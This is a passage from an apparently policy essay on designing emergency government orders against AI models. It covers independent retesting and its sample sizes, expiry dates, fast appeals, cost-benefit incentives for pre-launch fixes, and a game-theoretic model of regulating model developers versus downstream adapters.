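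A company must also be able to meet the conditions, so a government cannot credibly demand guardrails that nobody can bypass. It can set later deadlines for harder tasks, as Italy did for age verification.

Promises about later work need some legal force. Under the AI Act, if a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This would be firmer than the written promise that Indonesia accepted when it let Grok return. But Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

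Even good conditions cover only the fault they were written to fix. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to the software that Boeing had fixed.

### An independent retest

Someone other than the company should test the repair before the order ends. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and companies that refuse access risk a fine. In the United States, access depends mostly on agreements with the companies. Anthropic has promised computing power for government testing, which is helpful, but a tester that relies on the company's computers and staff is only partly independent.

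The test also has to be large enough. To show a failure rate below 1%, for example, a tester would need about 300 varied attempts with no failures, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Reuters' 98 requests to Grok were too few to show whether it had improved. An attacker who adapts to each refusal may also do better than a fixed list of prompts, so some testing should be open-ended.

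Keeping the prompts secret should usually make the result more reliable, but there is little direct evidence for this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI companies, their customers, an evaluator and a regulator over 40 rounds. When the evaluator kept its benchmarks private, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks, but less closely on a few.

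Dave and colleagues' result concerns satisfaction with a product rather than safety, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. The simulated regulator escalates its penalties gradually, but the experiment varied only the secrecy of the benchmarks, so it can't show whether gradual penalties work better than sudden ones.

Testers should check the final answer a user gets, including any answer Opus 4.8 gives after Fable 5's classifier blocks a request. The company could later loosen its filters if repeat tests still showed a low failure rate for harmful requests.

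Europe may have the legal access but too few people to use it. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and says there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A government without the staff to retest a model will rely on the company's own figures.

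### An expiry date

An emergency order should end on a fixed date unless officials renew it with new evidence. Existing law has such limits. When a national privacy authority uses the GDPR's urgency procedure to act outside its normal role, its measures can last at most three months. A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days and can be extended once.

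The right length for an order depends on how long a repair takes. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build a classifier, so 30 days might suit a filter problem. If a company has to retrain its model, 30 days would be too short, and officials might start renewing orders routinely.

An expiry date could let an unsafe model come back before testers have finished. A government could reduce this risk by allowing one short renewal on the original evidence and requiring a judge's approval for any further ones. Officials would then have a reason to start testing immediately.

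### An appeal that is fast enough to matter

An appeal should not automatically suspend an emergency order, because a company could then keep a dangerous model online just by appealing. Automatic suspension is acceptable for a penalty, such as the information campaign that OpenAI's appeal put on hold in Italy. A company under an emergency order instead needs a quick hearing, perhaps within a week, before a judge who can see classified evidence. The 200 days that the D.C. Circuit took in Anthropic's Pentagon case would be far too long.

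The judge would only need to check that officials had applied the published threshold, chosen the mildest remedy likely to work and treated similar models alike. This would address several of the complaints about the Commerce Department's June letter without requiring a judge to decide whether the model was safe or to assess exploit code in a week.

Courts should also be able to rule on an order after it ends. If officials withdraw each order before a judge can examine it, they may rely on a legally doubtful power for years. A statute could let the company, and perhaps its customers, obtain a ruling on whether an expired order was lawful.

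### What an order changes before launch

An order can improve safety at companies that never receive one, but only if fixing a flaw makes an order less likely. Suppose a company finds a flaw shortly before a launch, and an order would cost it $200 million (an invented figure). Let *p* be the chance of an order if the company launches without a fix, and *q* the chance if it fixes the flaw.

Without the fix, the company's expected loss is *p* × $200 million. With the fix, the company pays its cost, *C*, and still faces an expected loss of *q* × $200 million. Making the fix is therefore cheaper when

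*C* < (*p* − *q*) × loss.

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, the company can justify spending up to $80 million. If officials often act on weak evidence, so that *q* is 0.45, the company can justify spending only $10 million, even though an order against it is more likely than before. To restore the original incentive, the government would have to raise the loss from $200 million to $1.6 billion.

Clear thresholds and quick appeals therefore improve both safety and fairness, because they make a careful company less likely to receive an order anyway. Kessler's warning about the "tools at our disposal" may have raised *p* for other developers, but it gave them no way to work out *q*.

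The conditions for lifting an order also affect the calculation. The formula applies when a company can return after an order without making the fix. If the government requires the fix first, skipping it saves money only when no order comes. The most the company should spend on the fix then becomes (*p* − *q*) × loss ÷ (1 − *p*), which is $160 million in the first example. Letting a service return on a promise to make the fix would remove this extra incentive.

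Real companies can't know these probabilities exactly, and they have other reasons to fix flaws, such as their reputation. They can also avoid an order in other ways, such as skipping a small market or setting their filters to block everything that might alarm an official, which is what Moussouris expects US developers to do.

### Which company the rules should bind

Many companies build products on somebody else's model, so a government also has to decide whom to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The regulator sets a safety minimum for one or both, with penalties strict enough that nobody breaks the rules. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add more. They share the revenue under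 a deal negotiated beforehand, and if either rejects the deal, both get nothing.

In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and the cost of improving safety rises with the square of the improvement. They find that a weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no rule.

An invented example shows why. Suppose two companies split a product's revenue equally, each unit of safety adds 4 to that revenue, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

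Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of 1.8. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 regardless, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The developer earns 3.6 at no cost. The specialist pays 1.8² = 3.24 and keeps 0.36, which is still better than walking away.

Regulating both companies can avoid this. If the developer must deliver at least 1.2 units and the finished product must reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 units and earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. The product is safer and both companies earn more than without rules, because each can count on the other to do its share.

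The example keeps the revenue split fixed, but the companies in the model bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings. However, they assume that customers pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it, and real buyers and regulators often can't tell how safe an AI model is. Their analysis also covers standing rules that companies know in advance, so it provides no direct evidence about sudden orders.

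There is a case for giving regulators power over developers as well as over the companies that distribute or adapt their models. Ofcom, for example, had no jurisdiction over xAI, which made Grok. A company that builds medical software on a frontier model can add its own filters, but it usually depends on the developer to retrain the model.
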